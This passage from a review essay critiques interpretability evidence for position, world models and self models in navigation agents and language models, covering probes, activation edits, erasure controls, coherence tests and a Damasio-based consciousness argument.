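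Zhang shifted the activations in one of IRIS's layers by an amount $\alpha$ along each probe's direction and measured the KL divergence between the network's predictions before and after. The correlation between shift size and divergence was 0.97 for both the ball and the paddle. Zhang takes this as confirmation that the network uses these representations.

Almost any direction would give such a correlation. For small shifts, the divergence grows with the square of the shift:

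$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\alpha^2\;\hat{\mathbf{w}}^{\top} F\, \hat{\mathbf{w}},$$

where the matrix $F$ describes how sensitive the predictions are to changes in each direction. The choice of direction affects only the constant that multiplies $\alpha^2$. If the shifts are evenly spread between zero and some maximum, the correlation between $\alpha$ and $\alpha^2$ is itself 0.97. The correlation therefore says little about whether the probe's direction is special.

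The size of the divergence is more informative, but the paper gives no figure for random directions to compare it with. At $\alpha = 40$, the divergence was 0.033 for the paddle and 0.002 for the ball, and Zhang suggests that the network relies more on the paddle. But the same $\alpha$ may move one decoded position much further than the other, so a fair comparison would move both by the same number of pixels.

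A better test would examine the predicted screen as well, because the divergence would also rise if the ball vanished or the score changed. If shifting the ball's decoded position to the right makes the ball appear further right and leaves the paddle and bricks unchanged, the network, like the probe, uses that direction to determine the ball's position.

### Replacing a memory

*Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* (Jin and Jia, 2025) reports the experiment most directly relevant to navigation. A recurrent agent moves through 10 by 10 mazes with about 30% of the squares blocked, and it sees only the 3 by 3 block around itself. Whenever it reaches the goal, it returns to the start with its memory intact and can try a shorter path. Training favoured agents whose final path was short. In 10,000 new mazes, the agent reached the goal 96% of the time.

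Jin and Jia looked for the parts of the agent's 128-number hidden state that correspond to its route. They turned each path into an image of 21 by 21 pixels and applied canonical correlation analysis, which finds weighted sums of activations and weighted sums of pixels that correlate as strongly as possible. Each of the first ten pairs had a correlation above 0.8. The researchers then replaced the agent's hidden state with states from the best path through the maze, and measured how long the agent took to settle on a successful route:

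| Hidden state | Most common time to settle |
|---|---|
| Agent's own | About 250 steps |
| From the best path | About 50 steps |
| From the best path, with only the highly correlated dimensions kept and the rest randomised | About 50 steps |
| From the best path, with only the highly correlated dimensions randomised | About 250 steps |

The last two rows compare randomising the selected dimensions with randomising all the others. The researchers typically selected only 5 to 10 dimensions, so randomising the others disturbed far more of the memory, yet it did no visible harm. Randomising the selected few removed the whole benefit. The comparison would be less convincing if the dimensions were chosen by their variance, an alternative the paper mentions, because high-variance dimensions could contain most of what the memory holds.

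According to the paper's introduction, perturbing the key dimensions has a stronger effect, doubling path length and halving success. But in the experiment with replaced states, randomising those dimensions only returned the agent to its ordinary speed.

These results support the claim that the agent uses a memory of its route, but they do not show that it uses its position. Jin and Jia selected the dimensions by how well they matched the shape of the whole path, so the dimensions could instead encode the next few turns, the obstacles or the direction of the goal. To test whether this agent uses its position, a researcher would have to change only its stored position and keep the remembered maze and goal fixed.

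Replacing a state with a wrong one can also reveal what deleting it would miss. Rodrigues and Kang studied the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a network with 27 million weights that solves puzzles by repeatedly refining two internal states, a high-level one and a low-level one. In its maze task, the model receives a complete 30-by-30 maze and outputs a path from start to goal, so it is not an agent exploring its surroundings.

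When Rodrigues and Kang set the low-level state to zero for a single round, the share of valid paths never fell by more than 4.5 points. When they replaced it with the low-level state from a different maze, the share fell by 43 to 56 points. The network can probably rebuild missing information from the maze in its input, whereas information about the wrong maze causes errors. In Sudoku, replacing the high-level state with one from another puzzle made the network overwrite some of the given digits to fit that puzzle. This effect is specific enough to show that the state carries information about the puzzle.

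### When erasing the decoded direction changes nothing

Linear probes on the same network decoded many properties of the mazes and Sudoku puzzles, often with around 90% accuracy. Rodrigues and Kang then erased the probes' directions, which had almost no effect on the network's answers, and no more than erasing the same number of random directions. They conclude that the network's computation does not depend specially on the probes' directions.

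The network might still use the properties that the probes decoded, because some probes scored little better than a constant guess and so had found little information to erase. The network drew a valid path in 92.4% of 1,000 test mazes, so a probe that always answered "valid" would score about the same. The probes for path validity scored 95.7% on the high-level state and 92.1% on the low-level state. In Sudoku, the network filled in 81.8% of squares correctly, and the probes that predicted whether a square was correct scored 82.5% and 83.3%.

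A probe may also find only one of many directions that can be used to decode a property. Rodrigues and Kang trained their maze probes five times and compared the resulting directions by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. On the high-level state, the directions for walls had an average cosine of 0.79. For five other properties, including whether a square is a junction or lies close to the goal, the probes were 78% to 85% accurate, but their directions had an average cosine of only 0.02 to 0.19. If the network stores these properties redundantly, erasing one direction leaves other copies intact.

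An agent in a room could encode its position redundantly, with one group of units for its distance from the west wall and another for its distance from the east wall. Erasing the first distance would not change the agent's behavior if the policy could use the second.

This is a failure of *completeness*. An erasure is complete if it removes all the information about the property, and *selective* if it leaves everything else alone. Tiwari and colleagues attribute these two requirements to Canby and colleagues (2025). As a basic check for completeness, a researcher can train a new probe on the edited activations. If the new probe still decodes the column better than the occupancy and observation-only baselines, the information is still there. The researcher can then erase the new probe's direction too, and repeat until no new probe succeeds. Rodrigues and Kang report no such check, so their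 null result may come from an incomplete erasure.

Even a complete linear erasure can miss a nonlinear code. In the earlier example, the agent's column is $8 + s(d-7)$, where $s$ records the last wall it touched and $d$ its distance from that wall's edge column. If all combinations of $s$ and $d$ are equally common, the column has no linear correlation with either. A linear regression then finds nothing to erase, but the network can still compute the column from $s$ and $d$ and use it.

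The Othello network is a real case of this kind. It encodes whether each disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, so working out a disc's colour also requires knowing whose turn it is. Erasing the best linear directions for black and white would probably have left most of the ownership information in place, and the predictions might hardly have changed even though the network uses the board. For the same reason, erasing an agent's position in room coordinates could fail if the agent stores its displacement from the start or the goal.

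### When an edit changes more than position

A positive result has its own alternative explanations. The edit may have damaged the network in general, or changed something that goes with position.

A probe's weight vector can differ from the direction in which the activations change when the agent moves. Suppose one unit outputs the column plus the elapsed time, $u_1 = x + t$, and another outputs the time alone, $u_2 = t$. The probe decodes the column as $u_1 - u_2$, so its weights are $(1, -1)$. The smallest edit that moves the decoded column three squares east adds 1.5 to $u_1$ and subtracts 1.5 from $u_2$, which also sets the encoded time back by 1.5 steps. If the agent turns south at a certain time, it may now turn late, and a researcher could mistake the delay for a response to the new column.

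One remedy is to take the shift from the agent's own activations. The researcher averages them over visits to column 9, subtracts the average over visits to column 6 at the same time steps, and adds the difference to the state. In the example, this adds 3 to $u_1$ and leaves $u_2$ unchanged. But this method balances only the variables that the researcher thought to match. Separate probes for the row, the time, the last action and the goal can further check that the edit is selective, since their outputs should be the same before and after it.

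The researcher first checks that the network still functions, to rule out general damage. Tiwari and colleagues tested a probe for truthfulness in the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which was instructed to answer factual questions deceptively. They interpreted an edit only if the model still answered "True" or "False". An equivalent check for the agent in the room is whether it still walks steadily towards some place, without pushing against walls or going back and forth.

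The usual control shifts the activations in a random direction by the same distance as the real edit. This is a weak test, because in a space of 512 dimensions a random direction typically overlaps by about 4% with any direction that the policy uses. Activations also tend to vary much more in some directions than in others, so a random shift may be mostly along directions to which the network is insensitive. More demanding controls use the difference between randomly chosen real states, the direction of a probe for an irrelevant variable, or the direction of a probe trained on random labels. For an erasure, the control should remove as much of the activations' variation as the real edit does, since erasing the same number of directions can remove very different amounts of variation.

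Tiwari and colleagues give an instructive example of matching by number. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into thousands of features of which only a few are active at a time. They ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe and by how strongly the model's answer responded to them. They then removed sets of 16 features and counted how often the answer flipped between "True" and "False":

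| Features removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|
| High in both rankings | 13.0% |
| High in the probe's ranking only | 6.1% |
| Random | 1.0% |

Removing the features that ranked high only for the probe changed the probe's output the most, but it changed the model's answers less than half as often as removing the shared features did. At least in this case, the probe's weights are therefore a poor guide to what the model uses.

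The random set is a weaker control than its size suggests, because most features of a sparse autoencoder are inactive on any given input and removing an inactive feature changes nothing. The shared features also had an advantage because the researchers selected them partly for their influence on the answer. When they selected features on half of the data and tested them on the other half, the gap narrowed, with 12.2% for the shared features and 8.5% for the probe's.

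For the agent in the room, editing the stored row provides a strong control. Shifting it by three squares along the row probe's direction should make the agent miss the staircase to the north or south without changing its east–west moves. If shifting the stored row and shifting the stored column disturb the agent's path in the same way, neither edit has isolated a coordinate that the agent uses.

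## From a decoded position to a "world model" or "self model"

Even an edit that steered the agent as predicted would show only that the agent uses a stored position. Whether a stored position counts as a "world model" or "self model" depends on how those terms are defined. Immertreu and colleagues define both and argue from their position probes that the NetHack agents have a rudimentary form of each.

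### The argument from position to consciousness

Immertreu and colleagues take their framework from the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, whose theory of consciousness has three levels. The protoself is the brain's representation of the state of the body. Core consciousness adds a representation of the self, the world and how they affect each other. Extended consciousness adds memory, language and planning. Immertreu and colleagues apply the theory to reinforcement learning by treating rewards as a simplified stand-in for emotions.

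They define a world model as a neural network that maps external perceptions to an internal representation of the "essential structures and dynamics" of the environment. These include the layout of the room, the effects of moves and the consequences of events such as collisions. A self model does the same for perceptions of the agent's internal state. Core consciousness requires both models, along with a model of how the two relate.

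The argument has four steps:

1. A probe predicts the agent's position from its activations far more often than chance.
2. The activations therefore contain the information needed to locate the agent.
3. Locating itself from a narrow view and memory shows that the agent has internalised the structure of its environment, so it has a world model.
4. Integrated world and self models are necessary for core consciousness, so the agent has some of its precursors.

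Step 3 is the weak step. By the paper's definition, a world model has to capture layout and dynamics well enough for the agent to predict outcomes, but the probes measured only two coordinates. The paper calls self-localisation an "operational indicator" of the rest. That would be reasonable if agents could rarely locate themselves without a model of their surroundings, but an agent can do so by counting steps from a wall.

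The evidence for a self model is even weaker. The agents with memory received only the block of squares around them, and the researchers had left out the part of the network that processes NetHack's status line, which shows hit points, so these agents had no perceptions of an internal state for a self model to process. Immertreu and colleagues write that the self model forms implicitly in the LSTM's hidden and cell states, but they also cite the position scores from these same states as evidence of a world model.

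The paper's discussion is more cautious than its abstract. It says that an agent's ability to determine its position may suggest basic core consciousness, "but this is not conclusive", and that future research must separate self models from world models. It adds that having both would still not be sufficient for core consciousness, and denies that the results are evidence of consciousness in artificial agents. It also says that such agents, unlike animals, have no stake in their rewards. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) makes a similar stake a requirement. It argues that a self-model is neither sufficient nor necessary for minimal experience, because a subject must also be the one that inherits the consequences of the events it represents. If that is right, even proving that an agent has a self model would not settle whether it is conscious.

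### Three agents with the same probe score

We can compare stricter definitions by imagining three agents. Each walks through a 15 by 15 room with a few pillars, towards a staircase that never moves, and outputs one move at a time.

- The *coordinate reader* receives its column and row as input and moves to reduce its distance from the staircase, much as a thermostat turns on the heating when the temperature is below its setting.
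- The *step counter* sees only the 3 by 3 block around it. It works out its column and row by counting moves from the walls it has touched, and steers by the result.
- The *predictor* keeps the same count. It also remembers where the pillars are, and works out where a series of moves would take it before making any of them.

Suppose each agent stores its column in one unit and its row in another. Once the last two agents have found their walls, a linear probe locates all three perfectly.

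### A definition built on probing

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, start from the idea of a probe. Let $w$ be a state of the world, $\alpha(w)$ the data that the network receives about it, and $f_1$ the part of the network that turns those data into activations. The activations contain a world model if there are two suitably simple functions $\varphi$ and $g$ such that

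$$\varphi(w) = g\big(f_1(\alpha(w))\big).$$

For an agent in a room, $\varphi$ gives its true position and $g$ is the probe. The equation need only hold approximately, so an accurate position probe is direct evidence that it holds. All three agents meet this basic definition.

Li and colleagues recognise that the definition also admits trivial cases, and add conditions to exclude them. They count a world model as *learned* only if no comparably simple function could compute it from the input data. This excludes the coordinate reader, and an observation-only baseline tests this condition. If the input and the activations differ greatly in size, Li and colleagues suggest comparing the network with a random one, which amounts to an untrained-network baseline.

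For an agent with memory, the result depends on what counts as the input. The step counter passes easily if the input is only its current view. But its activations depend on its whole history, and if that history includes its moves, its displacement from the start is their sum, which a linear function can compute. Decoding displacement with a linear probe would therefore not show that the agent has learned a world model. The column is harder to compute, because the count restarts whenever the agent touches a wall. Li and colleagues give a more general warning, based on a theorem by the mathematician Floris Takens, that a series of partial observations often contains enough information to reconstruct a system's full state.

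A world model is *emergent* only if no simple function could compute it from the network's output. Simmons-Edler and colleagues' foraging agents do not meet this condition, because they were trained to report their position. The three imaginary agents do, because a single move does not reveal the column.

Finally, a world model is *causal* if it determines some aspect of the output that varies. Li and colleagues give the example of a network trained to continue Amazon reviews, in which one unit tracked whether a review was positive. Fixing that unit's value made the generated text positive or negative, depending on the value chosen. A position probe cannot test this condition because doing so requires an intervention.

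By these criteria, the step counter has a learned, emergent and causal world model, though the world it models consists of two numbers. Li and colleagues deliberately leave the effects of actions to future work, so an agent can meet their definition without predicting anything. Whether the NetHack agents have a "world model" therefore depends partly on the definition. They come fairly close to meeting this one, since the probes worked where the current view showed no walls, but the controls and interventions are missing. They are much further from meeting the definition that Immertreu and colleagues chose.

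### Being used and being wrong

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for saying that activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the system must use that information for its task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent it. The criteria draw on the philosophy of cognitive science, including Shea's account of representations as internal states that stand in exploitable relations to the world and help a system perform some task.

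A successful probe satisfies the information criterion. Harding's use criterion requires a selective edit that makes every plausible probe less certain about the property, and the system's performance must then get worse in a way that fits the edit. For example, if the edit removes information about the step counter's column, the agent should still reach the staircase's row but no longer reliably turn the correct way, east or west.

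The third criterion is there because information alone does not account for error. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, a 2024 paper on language models, notes that for the philosopher Fred Dretske, a state can carry the information that p only if p is true. Smoke, for example, cannot carry the information that there is a fire when there is none. Mutual information allows occasional mismatches, but it is a property of the whole set of activations and does not make any single state true or false.

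Suppose an agent is in column 9 and the probe outputs column 6. Either the probe decoded the activations wrongly or the agent misrepresented its position. Harding's test is to edit the activations to encode column 9. If the agent's moves improve as expected, the agent had misrepresented its position. Decoding accuracy counts both kinds of mistake as probe errors, so it cannot show how many errors in the NetHack study came from the agent.

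Researchers can use teleportation traps to look for such mistakes without editing any activations. If a trap moves the step-counting agent from one stretch of bare floor to another, the agent may keep counting from its old column. If the probe's output then matches the old count, and the agent walks to where the staircase would be if that count were right, the agent is wrong about its position and the probe has correctly decoded the mistake.

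The coordinate reader can also be wrong. If a faulty sensor adds 3 to its column, it will miss the staircase by three squares. Harding's examples concern properties of the input itself, and a network that copies a faulty reading represents its input correctly. But it misrepresents the agent's position in the room, which is what matters for reaching the staircase. Thermostat-like agents can therefore meet the requirements that a representation be used and that it can be wrong, but the requirement that it be learned excludes them.

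Philosophers disagree about whether misrepresentation belongs on the list. *Representation in large language models* (2025) adopts conditions close to Harding's first two but omits the third, on the grounds that representation and misrepresentation alone explain nothing. Even so, an agent acting on a wrong position is useful evidence that the decoded value guides the agent and is not merely something the probe can compute.

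### Testing whether the map is coherent

None of these criteria requires an agent to know how places connect. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested transformers trained on taxi rides in Manhattan for this knowledge. Each ride listed an origin, a destination and a series of turns such as "north" or "southeast", and the transformers learned to predict the next turn.

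Nearly all the predicted turns were legal, but checking legality is a weak test. In a version of Connect Four with columns 1,000 squares tall, random moves are legal more than 99% of the time. Vafa and colleagues therefore looked at longer continuations. *Compression* tests whether the network allows the same continuations after two routes that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination. *Distinction* tests whether the network finds the continuations that are possible from one state but not from another. They counted a continuation as allowed if the network gave every turn in it a probability above 1%.

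| Rides used for training | Linear probe for current intersection | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid rides with 75% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0% |
| Shortest paths with noisy distances | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 74% |

The probe scored 10% on an untrained transformer, so training had made the taxi's position much easier to decode. But the two networks trained on shortest paths mostly failed to treat different routes to the same place as equivalent. Replacing 1% of turns with random legal ones cut the first network's share of valid rides from 99% to 69%. The researchers also drew a street map from the rides that the random-walk network generated, and it had streets running in impossible directions and crossing over others.

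Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) later challenged that last piece of evidence in *World Modeling in Transformers*. They examined the activations of the random-walk network and found a largely accurate map. They inserted the code for an intersection, gave the network a move, and checked which intersection's code grew most. It was the correct neighbour for 76.6% of streets, and the correct neighbour was among the top five for 93.3%. They also edited the taxi's encoded position to be next to its destination. For 99.3% of the intersections they could test, the network's next move fitted the new position in at least one case. Requiring only one case is a lenient standard, but the result shows that the network can use the code.

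They think the network makes illegal turns because it sometimes loses its place on a good map. The codes for thousands of intersections overlap, and when the signal for the current one weakens, a wrong one can take over. This happened mainly when a long ride was still far from its destination, a situation that was very rare in training. Strengthening the correct signal made illegal turns less likely. In 94 pairs of routes that failed the compression test, the researchers could still decode the correct shared intersection at the end of both routes. A low compression score can therefore reflect errors later in the ride. The test measures whether the network behaves as if it had a coherent map, which depends on both the map and the network's ability to keep track of its position.

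The training method also matters. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trained a transformer on the taxi rides to predict both the next turn and its own next internal state. This method scored 0.71 on compression, the highest of the four compared.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) instead tests what networks learn from new data. In one of its environments, an agent moves left, moves right or stays put on a line of five positions. The researchers gave each position a random label, 0 or 1, and retrained a network on a few examples. If the network generalises by position, any two sequences of moves that end in the same place should get the same label. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, an LSTM scored 0.78 and a transformer 0.48, though both always predicted legal moves. The networks also tended to treat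 different positions alike if the same moves were legal there. They might therefore treat squares in the bare middle of a room alike, since every square there allows the same four moves.

A researcher could adapt the compression test to the agents in the room by bringing each one to the same square along two routes and comparing its next moves. (If the staircase were hidden, an agent could reasonably act differently after each route, because the routes would have ruled out different squares.) The coordinate reader passes automatically because the same square always gives it the same input, but it has no map and walks into pillars. The step counter detects a pillar only when it comes into view. The predictor starts around a remembered pillar before seeing it again, so only its behaviour shows that it represents where untried moves would lead.

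A probe trained to predict the results of untried moves could easily mislead. On open floor, it can predict where a move east would take any of the three agents by decoding the column and adding one, so the prediction would come from the probe rather than the agent. Researchers would have to test the probe on moves that a pillar outside the current view would block, and in layouts that were not in its training data.

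| Criterion | Coordinate reader | Step counter | Predictor | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations contain position | Yes | Yes | Yes | Position probe |
| Position is learned | No | Yes | Yes | Same probe on the input and on an untrained network |
| Position is emergent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Same probe on the output |
| Agent uses position | Yes | Yes | Yes | Intervention |
| Position can be wrong | Yes, with a faulty sensor | Yes, after an unnoticed move | Yes, after an unnoticed move | Correcting the activations, or moving the agent unnoticed |
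| Different routes to a square lead to the same behaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes | Behaviour after matched routes |
| Agent anticipates obstacles out of view | No | No | Yes | Behaviour near remembered obstacles |

### Where the agent is and which one it is

All three agents store their own position, but their activations don't have to mark it as theirs. An overhead camera system could store a robot's coordinates alongside those of several visitors, all as facts about the scene. The robot's own network could store the robot's coordinates in the same form. If the network tracks only one position, and its policy always steers by that position, it never has to represent whose position it is.

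Immertreu and colleagues suggest that a self model might rest on whatever stays stable in the agent's input, such as its own symbol at the centre of every view. But an input that never changes carries no information, so a network can ignore it and a probe has nothing to decode. They also propose giving agents internal variables such as hit points and rewarding changes in them. This would supply the missing perceptions of an internal state, but it would not by itself show that the agent represents the state as its own, because a network could store its own hit points in the same way as a monster's.

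The closest evidence comes from language models. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) reports a "self-index" in thirteen models, a pattern in the activations that marks a message as the model's own. Seven of the models use it to recognise their own messages. Removing the pattern made a model stop identifying itself as the writer of its own message, and adding it to a user's message made the model identify itself as the writer of that one. Editing the same pattern also changed which role a model took in a game that included no questions about who wrote what.

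These edits change whose message it is, not just what it says, which is the right kind of distinction for a self model. The pattern may still be closer to a label for the assistant's role than to a self, since all the models compared had trained on conversations that mark the assistant's turns. But twelve other models with such training had no self-index, so the markings alone do not produce one. The paper predicts that language-model agents use the self-index to tell their own earlier actions from user messages and tool results.

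A navigation agent could face a similar test in a room with two identical figures. The agent sees both, but its moves control only one, chosen at random in each episode. The other replays moves from an earlier episode, so its movement looks just as purposeful. The agent earns its reward when the figure it controls reaches the staircase, and it can identify that figure only by observing which one responds to its moves.

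If probes decode both figures' positions equally well, the researcher would look for another variable that records which figure the agent controls, and change only that variable. If the agent then starts choosing moves that would take the other figure to the staircase, it represents which figure is its own separately from where each figure is. The network might instead reserve certain units for the position of whichever figure it controls. Switching control halfway through an episode should then make those units change from encoding one figure's position to encoding the other's, once the agent has had time to detect the switch.
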